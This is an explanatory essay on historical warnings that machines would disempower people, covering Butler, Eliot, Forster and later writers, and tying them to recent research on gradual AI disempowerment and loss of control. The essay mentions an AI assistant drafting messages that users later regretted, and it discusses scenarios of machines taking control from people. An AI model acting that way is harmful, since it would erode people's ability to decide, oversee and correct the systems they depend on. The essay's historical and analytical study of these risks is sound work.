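# Early warnings that intelligent machines would disempower people, from Samuel Butler to the 1970s

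## What disempowerment by machines means, and who warned of it

Disempowerment by machines means that people lose to machines the ability to decide what happens to them and to their society. It need not involve violence. If a household robot killed its owner, anyone could see that something had gone wrong. The loss is harder to see if the robot cooks, pays the bills, picks the doctor and answers the letters, and does all of it well. After thirty years the owner is healthy and fairly content, but can't cook, doesn't know where the money is, and hasn't made an important decision in a decade. If the robot broke down, or began to arrange things in a way the owner disliked, the owner could do very little about it.

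Since at least 1863, writers have worried that machines would take power from people. That year the English author Samuel Butler predicted in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, that machines would one day keep people much as people keep horses and dogs. Over the next century or so, novelists and magazine writers took up the warning, followed by people who worked on computers.

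The fear that machines will make people redundant is distinct from the fear that they will revolt, although stories of revolt are better known. Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, surveyed 300 works and identified four hopes, each with a matching fear. They list the fear that machines will turn against people ("uprising") separately from the fear of becoming redundant ("obsolescence") and the fear that people will become redundant to each other ("alienation"). Obsolescence is the counterpart of the hope for a life free of work. This partly explains why warnings about it are hard to act on, since the machines that make people redundant also give them the freedom from work they wanted.

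### Power and welfare come apart

A kept horse may well live better than a wild one, and Butler thought people would probably be "better off" under the machines. But the horse has no say in how it lives, so the definition of disempowerment can't depend on happiness.

Recent writing on artificial intelligence separates the two in the same way. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a future in which people stay numerous and prosperous but permanently lose influence over the direction of civilization. They could keep formal authority without that influence; a parliament might go on voting, for example, though its votes had little effect. The loss counts as permanent only if people have no realistic way to regain their influence. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) hypothesize that human influence could erode step by step, with no sudden seizure of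 power. They call people disempowered when they are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". They distinguish a relative form, in which people may grow richer while their share of economic influence shrinks, from an absolute form, in which people struggle to meet basic needs. The older warnings are mostly about something like the relative form.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with the AI assistant Claude, defines disempowerment for one person in one situation rather than for a whole society. People are disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. By this definition, even a prisoner can be empowered. Perhaps the owner of the helpful robot can be too, as long as the robot tells the truth and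 does what the owner really values.

Butler and most of his successors would have found that too generous. They worried about what the owner could do if the robot stopped serving those values, and a definition based only on outcomes leaves this out. The wider definition, based on the ability to decide, fits the old warnings better, but it leaves open the hard question of whose ability counts. If ten people direct all the machines and everyone else lives on what they hand out, "humanity" has kept control in one sense, but nearly everyone has lost it. Butler wrote of "man" and didn't take up the question. Present usage isn't settled either. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) finds the discussion of "loss of control" over AI "both diverse and divided".

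### Four routes to it

The warnings usually begin with delegation, which means giving a machine a task or decision that a person used to handle. Delegation becomes dependence when the machine is hard or impossible to give up. Dependence alone isn't disempowerment, since someone may be unable to live without a pacemaker and still decide everything as before. To be disempowered, people must also lose something else, and the writers disagree about what.

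People may lose skills to machines. Deskilling is the loss of an ability, in a person or a society, because a machine now exercises it, and often it does no harm. Sharma and colleagues give the example of losing the ability to navigate by the stars while gaining satellite navigation. They see no disempowerment there, because people don't need that skill to perceive the world accurately or to act on their values. Deskilling becomes harmful when people lose the skills they need to judge the machine's work, repair the machine or manage without it. For example, a navigator who can't tell that the satellite position is wrong may run the ship onto rocks.

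People can also lose their choices while keeping their skills. A machine might forbid things for a person's own good, or the person might get into the habit of always taking its advice. Deference alone is again weak evidence of disempowerment, since children defer to parents and adults sometimes willingly hand authority to others. Sharma and colleagues ask whether deferring distorts people's beliefs or leads them to judge and act against their own values. They found severe potential for disempowerment in fewer than one in a thousand of the 1.5 million conversations they studied. But some people, most of whom could presumably have written their own messages, sent ones the assistant had drafted and regretted it afterwards, saying things such as "it wasn't me".

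Oversight is people's ability to understand what a machine is doing in time to correct or stop it. Owners who can switch off a robot have no oversight if they can't understand its accounts, or if they understand them only after the money is gone. People can therefore keep formal authority over a machine after they have lost control of it. Kulveit and colleagues expect this problem to grow with the use of AI labor, which they think will probably be too fast, large and complex for people to oversee closely.

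The loss of an economic role works differently, because it doesn't depend on how any one person deals with a machine. Workers who have never touched the machine lose their place when it does their job for less. Kulveit and colleagues argue that they lose power as well as income, since economies and states have served people fairly well partly because they needed people's labor. Workers can strike, and a government that relies on taxes from its citizens' work has a reason to keep them represented. A generous pension would replace the wages but wouldn't restore that leverage.

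These losses can occur separately. An airline pilot on full pay may forget how to fly by hand, while a weaver who has been laid off can still weave. More practice would help only the pilot. The losses also require different kinds of machine. A loom can take away a livelihood and a pocket calculator can take away a skill, though neither is intelligent. But to take over people's choices, or to act too fast and obscurely for anyone to follow, a machine generally has to do something like deciding. No such machine existed in 1863, so much of Butler's case had to rest on what machines would become.

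### What each generation had in front of it

By then the English had been fighting over machinery for decades. Workers had smashed so many weaving machines that Parliament made machine-breaking a capital crime, according to *Do we need Asimov's Laws?* (2014). The best known of the machine-breakers were the Luddites, whose main concern was their own working conditions. The wider public debate about machines replacing workers was called the Machinery Question. Monti, in *Automated Futures in Early English Science Fiction*, reads Butler's letter as Luddite feeling taken to its extreme.

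Two newer influences turned Butler's attention from the fate of workers to the fate of the species. One was the sight of machines making machines, which the politician and novelist Benjamin Disraeli had called "the mystery of mysteries" in *Coningsby* (1844). The other was Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859). According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of early ideas about self-reproducing machines, within a year of the book's publication the American botanist Asa Gray was comparing natural selection with the gradual improvement of boats and wondering what would follow if boats could breed. Butler read Darwin soon after arriving in New Zealand, where he was starting out as a sheep farmer some 90 miles from Christchurch. In his letter, he traces a line of descent from the lever to the machinery of the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship, and asks where the line is heading.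 He mentions steam engines, clocks and watches, but no calculating machines.

The novelist George Eliot took up the theme in 1879, in a chapter about machines that take over unskilled work first and eventually intellectual work. Butler thought Eliot had "cribbed" it from him. *Babbage Meets Darwin* argues that Eliot, who had read Darwin within days of publication, could easily have reached the idea independently.

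By 1909 the machine to think about was the telephone network. Britain had 175,300 telephones at the start of 1900 and 610,600 at the start of 1910, according to figures the Postmaster-General gave Parliament (Hansard, 1930). *History of The Electrophone* (Kitcher) describes a London service, trading from 1895, whose subscribers could ring an exchange and ask to be connected to a theatre, a music hall or a church. E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909) opens with a woman alone in a small room that throbs with music though it contains no instruments. The idea extended a service that well-off Londoners could already rent.

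Electrophone subscribers could give up the service when they got bored, and many did. The Post Office noted that the company often failed to keep subscribers for long, and Kitcher describes the device as more a novelty than a necessity. So when Forster described a society that had no way to give up such a luxury, he was imagining a dependence he didn't see around him.

The most famous version of the revolt story is Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which also introduced the word "robot". Writers in American magazines continued to give the quieter warning. In "The Machine" (1935), the science fiction writer and editor John W. Campbell imagined people whom a benevolent machine had looked after for too long.

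The first electronic computers, plans for automatic factories and the term "automation" all appeared in the 1940s and 1950s. The economist Frederick Pollock, whom Monti quotes, defined automation in 1957 as a technique for replacing people in operating and directing machines, and in controlling what the machines produce. The word "directing" is important because a machine in Butler's day needed someone to mind it, and automation was now removing that job too. The American science fiction writers Jack Williamson and Isaac Asimov wrote about machines that protect people by deciding for them. The novelist Kurt Vonnegut wrote about people whom industry no longer needed.

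Some of the later warnings came from inside the field. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who worked out much of the theory of computing, expected machines to take control eventually. Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, wrote in 1960 that the catastrophe Butler foresaw "comes nearer and nearer" as machines grow more capable. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote a conversation program in the 1960s and saw people confide in it. His 1976 book is about decisions that computers should not make even if they can.

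The main works, with the route that carries most weight in each:

| Author | Work | Year | Form | Main route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butler | *Darwin Among the Machines* | 1863 | Newspaper letter | Losing choice |
| Butler | *Erewhon* | 1872 | Satirical novel | Losing choice |
| Eliot | "Shadows of the Coming Race" | 1879 | Satirical dialogue | Losing an economic role |
| Forster | *The Machine Stops* | 1909 | Short story | Losing skill |
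| Campbell | "The Machine" | 1935 | Magazine story | Losing skill |
| Williamson | "With Folded Hands" | 1947 | Magazine story | Losing choice |
| Asimov | "The Evitable Conflict" | 1950 | Magazine story | Losing choice and oversight |
| Wiener | *The Human Use of Human Beings* | 1950 | Book for general readers | Losing an economic role |
| Turing | "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory" | 1951 | Talk | Losing oversight |
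| Vonnegut | *Player Piano* | 1952 | Satirical novel | Losing an economic role |
| Wiener | "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation" | 1960 | Journal article | Losing oversight |
| Weizenbaum | *Computer Power and Human Reason* | 1976 | Book for general readers | Losing choice and oversight |

### How far to trust the record

Every work in the table is in English, which partly reflects where historians have looked. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018) surveys writing about evolving machines from the 1860s to the 1950s. Taylor and Dorin searched mainly in English and say they may have missed work in other languages. They also suspect that the works they reviewed, most of them by young white men, are biased towards dystopia.

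Some of these writers knew Butler's work. Taylor and Dorin note that Forster acknowledged Butler's influence, and both Turing and Wiener mentioned Butler by name. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if each had reached the same conclusion independently.

The tone of these warnings is harder to judge. Butler signed his 1863 letter "Cellarius" and ended it by demanding the destruction of every machine. Two years later, in another letter to the same newspaper, he described machines as extra limbs that improve the people who use them. Commentators still disagree about whether he meant to support Darwin or criticize him, and Monti doubts that he intended the passages on bondage to machines as a call to political struggle. In Eliot's chapter, the fears are those of a narrator arguing with a cheerful friend. The arguments may still be good, but a quotation from Butler is weak evidence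 of what he thought would happen.

Fiction can show, step by step, how people might lose control without being attacked, which is useful because many readers wouldn't otherwise have thought it possible, but it can't show how likely that is. The author can simply stipulate the parts that are hard to justify, such as that nobody kept a manual. These works are best read as arguments and thought experiments. Even their factual claims tend to lack figures. Butler wrote that every day more men were "bound down as slaves" to tend the machines. A census might have helped to check this, but he gave no count of the men or the machines.

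## Samuel Butler: people serve the machines that will replace them

Butler's 1863 letter is full of jokes, but it also makes a serious argument. He first says that machinery has changed quickly and enormously, while animals and plants have hardly changed at all. He then describes machines as a new kingdom of life, which followed animals as animals had followed plants and plants had followed minerals. He considers the machines of his day only primitive ancestors of those to come.

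Machines don't breed by themselves, so something else has to do for them what natural selection does for animals. Butler says in a single clause that usefulness to people does this, but the process is easy to fill in. Makers turn out slightly different machines, buyers prefer some of them, and makers copy those and drop the rest. The machines need no wishes or plans for this to work. Butler also finds signs of descent in machines like those Darwin found in animals. He says the watch descends from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and may one day drive clocks to extinction. In a footnote he gives the example of the small stub under the bowl of his tobacco pipe, a useless remnant of the broad foot that pipes once rested on.

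People are also giving machines a "self-regulating, self-acting power", which Butler expects to do for machines what intellect does for people. He names no device, but the governor of a steam engine fits the description. As the engine speeds up, two spinning weights swing outwards and partly close the steam valve, so nobody has to watch the engine. After ages of such additions, Butler says, people will be the inferior race, in the position of the horse and the dog. Machines will surpass them in power and in self-control, because machines feel no greed, jealousy or guilt.

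Selection is the weak step in Butler's argument. Breeders have selected dogs for usefulness for thousands of years and have got animals that herd and guard, and nobody expects them to take over. If machines survive by being useful to people, we should expect more useful machines, and Butler needs a further reason to think they will end up in charge. In 1863 he points mainly to the growing number of people who spend their lives tending or improving machines. But people can tend something without being ruled by it, as Butler did with the sheep he was raising at the time. He found a better reason in 1872.

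### Why the machines would be kind

Butler expects machines to treat people kindly because they would depend on people, and owners generally look after what they depend on. In his account, people would have to feed and repair the machines, help at their births and work their corpses into new machines. He compares this to people's need for animals. If every animal in Great Britain died and foreign trade stopped, a great many people would die too, and he argues that machines would be at least as badly off without people.

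Machines' need for people gives them a reason to keep people alive and working, but not necessarily to be kind to them. A farmer needs sheep and still eats them. Butler anticipates this objection, joking that eating meat has added more to animals' happiness than it has taken away, and adds that machines can't eat people anyway. But people can be treated badly without being eaten. Mill owners needed their workers every day, and many of those workers still had miserable lives. People are kind to dogs partly because they are fond of them, and although Butler frees his machines from all bad passions, he doesn't give them any affection for people.

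Butler thinks machines' dependence on people for the survival of their kind would protect people only until machines had reproductive organs of their own. He is inconsistent about whether that will happen. In one place he says that the births of machines will always remain in human hands, and a few lines later that the organs may develop after all, because people want them to. Nothing would please "our infatuated race" more, he writes, than "a fertile union between two steam engines". If so, people are working to remove their only protection. A machine that could build, fuel and repair other machines would have little need for people. Butler's comparison of people to horses is less comforting than he meant it to be, because the number of working horses in Britain and America fell steeply once motor vehicles could do their work.

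Butler doesn't follow this up. The rest of the letter is about people who already serve machines and whether they can stop.

### The closing dilemma

Butler demands that people destroy every machine immediately, with no exceptions. If anyone objects that this is impossible, he says, that "at once proves that the mischief is already done", meaning that people have raised a race they can't destroy and their servitude has begun. By this reasoning, even people who call his demand impractical seem to confirm his fears.

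People can depend on machines without being disempowered by them, so Butler's conclusion doesn't follow. A city of a million people can't give up its water pumps, but its council can still move them, replace them or raise the price of water. Being ruled means having to follow someone else's decisions, and engines in 1863 didn't make decisions.

"Impossible" also covers several situations. People might starve without machines. They might be able to manage without them but prefer not to. Or each person might be willing to stop using them if everyone else did, but have no way to arrange it. The second situation isn't servitude, since someone who likes trains and so doesn't wreck them is making a choice. Butler doesn't allow for this possibility, because he treats contentment as another symptom of servitude, calling people "absolutely acquiescent in our bondage". By that standard, only someone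 who started smashing machines could count as free. The third situation is nearer to what he feared. People in it have lost a choice that they could only make together, but they lost it through their dealings with one another, and it hasn't passed to the machines.

A related argument is stronger. Suppose that machines do one day make decisions, and that people dislike those decisions. People's strongest response would be to switch the machines off, but they can't credibly threaten to do that if they can't live without them. Dependence is then dangerous because it would later keep people from switching the machines off, and the time to worry about it is before the machines can decide anything. Butler moved towards this position in *Erewhon*.

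### What the novel adds

The 1863 letter was the first part of *Erewhon* that Butler wrote, according to his *Preface to the Revised Edition* of 1901. In the novel, a traveller crosses a mountain range and finds a country with almost no machinery. "The Book of the Machines", which fills three chapters, is his translation of the treatise that persuaded the people there to get rid of their machines.

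The learned Erewhonian who wrote the treatise first answers the objection that machines have no minds. He argues that someone who saw the earth when it was a hot, lifeless ball would have sworn that consciousness could never arise there, yet it did. Molluscs have little consciousness, and animals with a great deal of it came later. Machines have little or none now, but that doesn't guarantee they never will. He fears the speed at which machines are changing, rather than any existing machine, and wants people to check it while they still can. In *Erewhon*, he also points to engines that do sums faster than people.

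He also has a new answer to the objection that machines can't breed. He says that other machines helped to make almost every machine that exists. Red clover needs bees to carry its pollen, yet nobody concludes that it has no reproductive system, and people can do for machines what bees do for clover. Taylor and Dorin describe this as a shift from the reproduction of single machines to that of whole groups of them. On this account, machines can progress without mating with each other, but they still need people in order to reproduce.

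The treatise improves on the letter most by explaining why people would keep developing machines against their own interests. The Erewhonian says that machines have preyed on people's "grovelling preference" for material over spiritual gain, and that they "serve that they may rule". Animals improve by struggling with one another, but machines can't struggle, so people do it for them. Those who adopt the best machinery prosper, and those who keep inferior machines, or don't try hard enough to invent better ones, fall behind their competitors and may be ruined.

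If one of two cotton mills in a town buys faster looms and cuts its prices, the other has to buy them too or close, even if both owners believe the new looms are bad for the town. This supplies the reason that was missing in 1863, because it shows that a machine can be useful to each person who buys it and still leave the buyers as a group with less control than they had. This can happen without the looms being alive or wanting anything. But the example also weakens the claim that the looms are the masters, since the pressure on the second mill comes from the first mill and its customers. A law or an agreement between the owners might relieve that pressure, whereas nobody could make such an agreement with a rival species.

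The novel also raises the fear that human bodies will degenerate. This fear belongs to a second Erewhonian writer, who defends machines as extra limbs, although Taylor and Dorin present it as Butler's own. The writer worries that machines will "so equalise men's powers" that weak people survive and have children as readily as strong ones, until the body becomes a useless remnant. He is thinking of inheritance over many generations, not of individuals losing skills, as when a clerk forgets how to add because a machine does it.

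### Where the Erewhonians drew the line

"The Book of the Machines" proposes destroying as many machines as people can do without, rather than repeating the demand to destroy them all. It rules out complete destruction because machines have made people what they are, even in how they think and feel. It admits that even partial destruction would be terrible, since the population has grown on the strength of steam power and withdrawing steam suddenly would be like doubling the population with no more food. In 1863 Butler had treated the impossibility of giving up machines as proof of slavery, but the treatise argues that people should act early because giving machines up will do more harm every year.

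The Erewhonians took his advice, some five hundred years before the traveller arrives. The machinists and the anti-machinists fought a civil war that is said to have killed half the population. The anti-machinists won, wrecked all the more complicated machines, and burned the engineers' workshops and every treatise on mechanics. They agreed to destroy everything invented in the previous 271 years. They reached that figure after years of arguing over a kind of mangle, a laundry press that washerwomen liked. They finally ruled the mangle dangerous and set the limit just far enough back to include it. They also made further invention a crime.

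A cut-off date is easy to apply, and the ban on new inventions does follow from the treatise, which is about the speed of change. The case against the mangle is harder to see. A machine's age is a poor guide to its danger, but both parties could accept a rule based on age anyway. Butler adds another absurdity in the war itself, when the Professors of Inconsistency and Evasion insisted that the anti-machinists use every known improvement in weapons, and the two sides invented several new ones. The anti-machinists won by joining the competition in machinery that they wanted to end. By the traveller's time the danger seems so remote that scholars collect the broken machines and work out what each was for, much as an English antiquary might study flint arrowheads.

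### How seriously Butler meant it

Some of the first reviewers took the machine chapters as an attempt to make Darwin's theory look ridiculous. According to the Darwin Correspondence Project, *Erewhon* came out anonymously in 1872, the *Athenaeum* named Butler as the author on 25 May, the first printing had sold out by the end of that month, and a second edition followed in July. In his *Preface to Second Edition*, Butler wrote that few things would be more distasteful to him than to laugh at Darwin. He said he was surprised that no reviewer had thought of the book at which "such an example of the specious misuse of analogy" would most naturally be aimed, but he refused to name it.

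Butler had already named his target privately, in a letter to Darwin of 11 May 1872. It was *The Analogy of Religion* (1736), in which the theologian Joseph Butler defended Christianity by comparing it with the natural world. In the letter, Samuel Butler called the idea that machines would supplant people an "obviously absurd theory", which he had first developed for fun and "without a particle of serious meaning". In the novel he wanted to show how plausible an absurd claim can become with a little ingenuity and distortion. He had kept quiet about his target partly because the novel was heretical enough already, and partly because an explanation would have spoiled the effect.

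The denial is very plain, but there are reasons to discount it a little. Butler admired Darwin and feared he had insulted him, and calling the whole thing a joke was the quickest way to make amends. He also put more work into the letter than most people would put into a joke. In the 1901 edition, he recalled rewriting and enlarging it in 1865 for another paper, the *Reasoner*, before using it again in the novel. Monti finds passages in *Erewhon* where satire of the present and worry about the future are hard to separate.

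The 1901 preface gives a better clue to what Butler believed. He says there that a second newspaper article, which treated machines "from a different point of view", eventually led him to the theory of his book *Life and Habit* (1877), and that he believes this theory to be quite sound. So after more than thirty years, he vouched for the line of thought that began with machines as extra limbs, the opposite of machines as rulers. He probably never believed that machines would rule people, but he seems to have found the question of how people and machines shape each other worth most of a decade's thought.

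His explanation also helps because it shows where he thought the argument went wrong. If the chapters show how far a bad analogy can be pushed, a reader can remove the analogy and see which claims remain. The promise of kindness goes, because it rests on the comparison with horses and dogs, and so does the idea that a clock and a watch belong to one family line. The argument still includes the claims that a mill owner must buy the new looms or close, and that a population depends on steam power for its food. Neither claim depends on machines being like animals, and an economist could investigate both.

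### George Eliot's version

In *Shadows Of The Coming Race* (1879), Eliot approached the question through work. The chapter is a quarrel between its narrator, Theophrastus, and his friend Trost, whose name is German for "consolation". When Theophrastus is depressed by the ugly jobs many people have to do, Trost assures him that machinery will soon do them all. Theophrastus wonders what will then become of people who aren't fit for anything higher.

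The narrator's first example is a machine at the Bank of England that weighs gold sovereigns one at a time and throws out the light ones. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an essay on Eliot's chapter, Small (2020) traces the machine to a design in development since 1842. The Bank had used the refined version regularly since 1866, so Eliot was describing an ordinary machine. It differs from Butler's steam engines because it judges each coin. The narrator then moves to a machine that draws the right conclusion from premises, and predicts an automaton that will also find true premises.

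Trost replies that machines are slaves. They need people to build, feed and regulate them and to interpret their output, and "When we cease, they cease." Butler had used the same dependence to argue that machines would treat people kindly. The narrator answers that, as Trost himself has said, machines need less tending as they improve. If that continues, they may one day supply, repair and reproduce themselves, and they will then no longer depend on people. Trost can't easily claim both that machines will free people from labour and that they will always need people's labour.

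His second, better reply is that machines will open up so many new subjects that minds much stronger than the narrator's would need ages to exhaust them, so people will have more to do than before. The narrator doesn't deny that the work will exist, but he doubts that ordinary people will be able to do it. He suggests that his own mediocrity helps him see this, since very energetic people find it hard to imagine being superfluous. New work is reassuring only if the people who lost their old work can do it, and if machines can't do it better.

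Eliot also changes the order of events. Butler's people lose their position once machines have surpassed them, but in Eliot's chapter most people have decayed long before the self-reproducing machines arrive, because they have too little left to do. All but a few inventors and thinkers have become "pale, pulpy", and those few wear out their nerves trying to keep up. Natural selection then eliminates the human race, which had already become unimportant. People aren't kept as pets, because the new machines don't need attendants.

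Eliot's most original addition is the idea that the machines might not be conscious. Butler gives his machines serene and contented minds, and the Erewhonian author argues at length that machines might become conscious. Eliot's narrator imagines a parliament of machines with excellent manners and infallible logic but no consciousness. Eventually machines all over the planet might carry on speeches and discussions in silence, with nobody there "even to enjoy the silence". Butler's readers could console themselves that people would have worthy successors, but that consolation fails if the successors feel nothing, however capable they are.

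Small reads the chapter as a parody of two speakers who both reason badly. The narrator jumps from processes nobody understands, such as machines multiplying by "fission or budding", to the claim that machines must drive people out. Trost's picture of the good life, in which street cleaners freed by a brass button contemplate the origins of epic poetry, is just as silly. Eliot has the narrator say at the end that nobody really holds these premises, which is a reason to be cautious, as with Butler, about inferring her own beliefs from the chapter. But the dispute over who will be able to do the new work is real, even if both speakers are ridiculous.

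Butler had some grounds for accusing Eliot of copying, since the two texts share a good deal. In both, machines reproduce, human bodies waste away, and the outcome depends on natural selection. Trost also calls machines limbs of the human organism, as Butler's second Erewhonian does, and a reader who found this theory alongside the warning in both books might well suspect copying. But both ideas were in circulation. The German philosopher Ernst Kapp had published a theory of tools as projections of human organs in 1877, as Small points out, although there is no record that Eliot read it. Eliot's coin-weighing machine, concern with work and unconscious successors are not in Butler. Her title points to another book, Edward Bulwer-Lytton's novel *The Coming Race* (1871).

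Butler knew *The Coming Race* well, because people had said that *Erewhon* owed its success to it. In the preface to his second edition, he explained that he had written all of *Erewhon* except the last twenty pages and a few insertions before he saw an advertisement for the novel, and that he had avoided reading it until his own proofs were done. When he read it, the "many little points of similarity" surprised him, since he knew that the two books were entirely independent. Eliot could also have said that she wrote independently of *Erewhon* and was surprised by the similarities.

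## E. M. Forster: comfort destroys skill and understanding

Butler argued that people would come to depend on machines completely, but he said little about how daily life would feel by then, or why nobody would object along the way. Forster described both in "The Machine Stops" (1909), his only science fiction story. People live underground all over the world, each alone in an identical room, and a single system called the Machine supplies everything they need. It works for a very long time, and nearly every step towards the collapse seems harmless when people take it. Then the Machine fails, and the people in the underground cities die.

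### How comfort leads to collapse

The decline begins with convenience. Vashti, who lectures on the history of music, has buttons for food, clothing, hot baths and literature, and she knows several thousand people whom she hardly ever meets. Her civilization is proud of bringing things to people, rather than using transport to bring people to things as an earlier one did. But she can't change what the Machine supplies. Her bed is too large for her, but all beds are the same size, and a smaller one would require vast alterations to the Machine. So she has already lost some say over her own life while the Machine still works, though in a matter too small to trouble her much.

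Because people rarely go out, they come to find it unpleasant, and then improper. Vashti hasn't seen the tunnel outside her door since her last child was born, and it terrifies her. When she takes an airship to visit her son Kuno, she is upset by the smell, horrified by the sunlight, and outraged when an attendant puts out a hand to steady her. People in her world live for ideas but prefer to get them from one another. When the ship passes over the Himalayas, the Caucasus and Greece, she wants the view covered each time because it gives her no ideas.

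This is why hardly anybody objects when the authorities abolish respirators, some years after Kuno's unauthorized trip outside. People believe that the air on the surface is deadly, so they need a respirator to go out. A few lecturers complain that they can no longer visit the things they lecture about, but they give way when they find that a lecture on the sea is just as stimulating if they compile it from other lectures on the sea.

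One of the most advanced lecturers makes a principle of this. "Beware of first-hand ideas!" he tells his audience. He says ideas should be second-hand, and if possible tenth-hand, to keep them away from direct observation. He advises his listeners to learn about the French Revolution through a chain of commentators that runs back through Carlyle to Mirabeau, who took part in it. He says their descendants will be even better placed to judge it because the chain will be longer.

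People who check their beliefs only against other people's beliefs can't easily find out that they are wrong. Vashti is sure that no higher form of life survives above ground, because no airship has detected any and no lecturer has mentioned any. But Kuno points out that nobody looks out of the airships, and he says he met a woman living on the surface.

The people who run the Machine also understand it less every year. Its designers left full directions when they died, and each of their successors mastered a portion of them. The better someone knows his own duties, the less he knows about his neighbour's, until nobody in the world understands the whole. Forster describes this as "increased efficiency and decreased intelligence", and nobody objects because the efficiency is real. Specialization doesn't have to end this way. Probably nobody understands every part of a modern airliner, but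 some engineers are responsible for making the parts work together, and Forster's world seems to have nobody doing this.

People begin to worship what they can't explain. Everyone owns one book, the Book of the Machine, which lists the right button to press in every situation. Vashti kisses her copy in secret. Later, people praise the Machine openly, and new editions of the Book open with prayers, though everyone avoids the word "religion" and still agrees in theory that people made the Machine. Worshippers are unlikely to look for mistakes in a manual they pray to. According to the Book, the official exits are the only way out. When Kuno says he has found another, Vashti is shocked that he looked and can't believe it exists.

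Forster doesn't blame a tyrant for all this. In his story, even the people at the top don't decide where their society is going. The Central Committee announced the end of respirators and the return of religion, but it was "no more the cause of them than were the kings" of an earlier age the cause of war. It gave way to a pressure whose source nobody knew. The airships likewise fly on schedule with almost no passengers, because continuing the service is easier than stopping it. The Committee does still punish disobedience by expelling people to the surface, and the Machine drags Kuno back underground by force.

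"Pressure" is a vague explanation. Butler's explanation, competition between the owners of machines, is better, but Forster can't use it because his world has only one Machine. The story suggests instead that each change suits people because the previous one has already altered them. Vashti's generation gives up its respirators without a struggle because hardly anyone wants to go out, whereas people who enjoyed travel would have fought to keep them.

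The Machine's first faults are small. Vashti hears gasping sighs in her favourite symphonies and complains to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, which runs the Machine's repair system. It promises to fix them shortly. When she threatens to go to the Central Committee, she learns that it accepts no personal complaints and that she must complain through the same committee she is complaining about. She asks whether anyone else has complained, and the committee refuses to answer because the question is "unmechanical". The refusal does more damage than the delay, because without knowing how many other people hear the sighs, Vashti can only put them down to her own bad luck. A friend of hers can't tell whether a jarring noise comes from the wall or from inside the friend's own head.

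After a while Vashti accepts the sighs as part of the tune. The artificial fruit turns mouldy, the bath water begins to stink and the poetry machine produces bad rhymes. People complain bitterly about each fault, then get used to it and forget it. Because they compare the Machine with how it was last month, it never seems much worse to them.

Then beds fail to appear all over the world, and people can't get used to going without sleep. They suspect a saboteur and call for his death. The Committee calms them by admitting that the Mending Apparatus itself needs repair, and the lecturer on the French Revolution urges everyone to wait patiently for it to recover. Until it does, nothing else can be repaired. The air grows foul and the light dims. Somebody asks the inhabitants of Sumatra to learn how the central power station works, though it is in France. Finally the entire communication system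 stops without warning, and then the light and air fail.

### Which loss brings the end

The story combines three claims, any of which could be true without the others. Individuals lose abilities they no longer use. Society loses the knowledge it needs to repair its machines. And people stop noticing that things are getting worse.

The clearest example of personal weakness comes when a passenger boarding the airship drops his Book. In his room the floor would have lifted it back to him, but here it stays where it fell. He feels his arm muscles to see how they have failed him, and everyone walks on board without picking it up. But the authorities also keep people weak by killing infants who look likely to grow up strong, and they refuse to let Kuno become a father because they don't want more people like him. So the story is weaker evidence than it seems that comfort alone makes people feeble.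 Modern experiments on skill loss can partly test that claim.

Kuno also shows that a person can reverse some of the damage. He walks up and down a railway platform until he is tired. Then he exercises every day until he can hold a pillow at arm's length for several minutes, and he climbs out through an old ventilation shaft. He was stronger than most people to begin with, but nobody else in the story tries.

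People die at the end of "The Machine Stops" mainly because nobody knows how to make repairs anymore. If a few engineers could have fixed the Mending Apparatus, which repaired the Machine, everyone else could have survived despite being weak. Stronger people who couldn't fix the Machine would still have lost their light and air, although more of them might have climbed to the surface.

Nobody recovers that knowledge in time because people fail to notice the decline. The designers' directions apparently still exist, divided among people who each know a part, and the sighs in the music are an early warning. If people had heeded it, they might have put the directions back together, or at least practised breathing the outside air. Instead they learn to enjoy the symphony with the sighs in it. In *When the Machine Stops*, March-Russel reads the story more broadly, as partly about people's shrinking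 capacity to imagine and share an alternative to the world they have.

Forster's ending also depends on two assumptions. The first is that one Machine serves the whole planet, so no one outside it can help. If each city had run its own machine, the others could have learned from the first failure. Vashti's door still opens when almost nothing else works, because its simple hinge has no connection to the power station. The second assumption is that the Mending Apparatus breaks down after working for so long. Forster never explains why it does. Taylor and Dorin describe it as an early image of a machine that maintains itself, and if it had done that job perfectly, the Machine would never have stopped.

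Better maintenance would have saved the lives of the Machine's users without giving them any more say in how they lived. Kuno says "we cannot make it do our will now" well before the first fault appears, and he is right, since even the Central Committee can't control it. People had already lost control of the Machine when its collapse turned that loss into a disaster.

Recent readers have mostly praised the story for its predictions. Critics in the 1960s found it tedious and too fanciful, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *Great Books*, but in 2020 the BBC's Will Gompertz called it an astonishingly accurate description of life in lockdown. Vint Cerf, one of the internet's designers, thought it sounded like everybody on Zoom. These are good predictions, but they don't show that Forster was right about what would follow. The lockdowns may even count slightly against him, because after months of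 video calls many people were eager to meet in person.

### What is wrong with a world where nothing goes wrong

Forster later described "The Machine Stops" as a reaction to one of the early utopias of H. G. Wells, the English novelist who imagined planned and highly mechanized societies. The people in the story have many of the benefits expected of such a society. Nobody is hungry or does heavy work, everyone has the same kind of room, and there is endless time for music and ideas. A reader who shares Wells's hopes therefore can't blame the disaster on poverty or a greedy ruling class.

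Forster took from Butler the fear that people's bodies would waste away, but not the hope that machines would be kind. Kuno compares people to blood corpuscles in the Machine's arteries and says that "if it could work without us, it would let us die".

George Orwell (1937) later made the case against Wells directly in *The Road to Wigan Pier*. He spends a chapter on why so many people are put off socialism by the mechanized future they associate with it. Orwell thinks Butler saw people's dependence on machines clearly but exaggerated it for a joke instead of working out its consequences.

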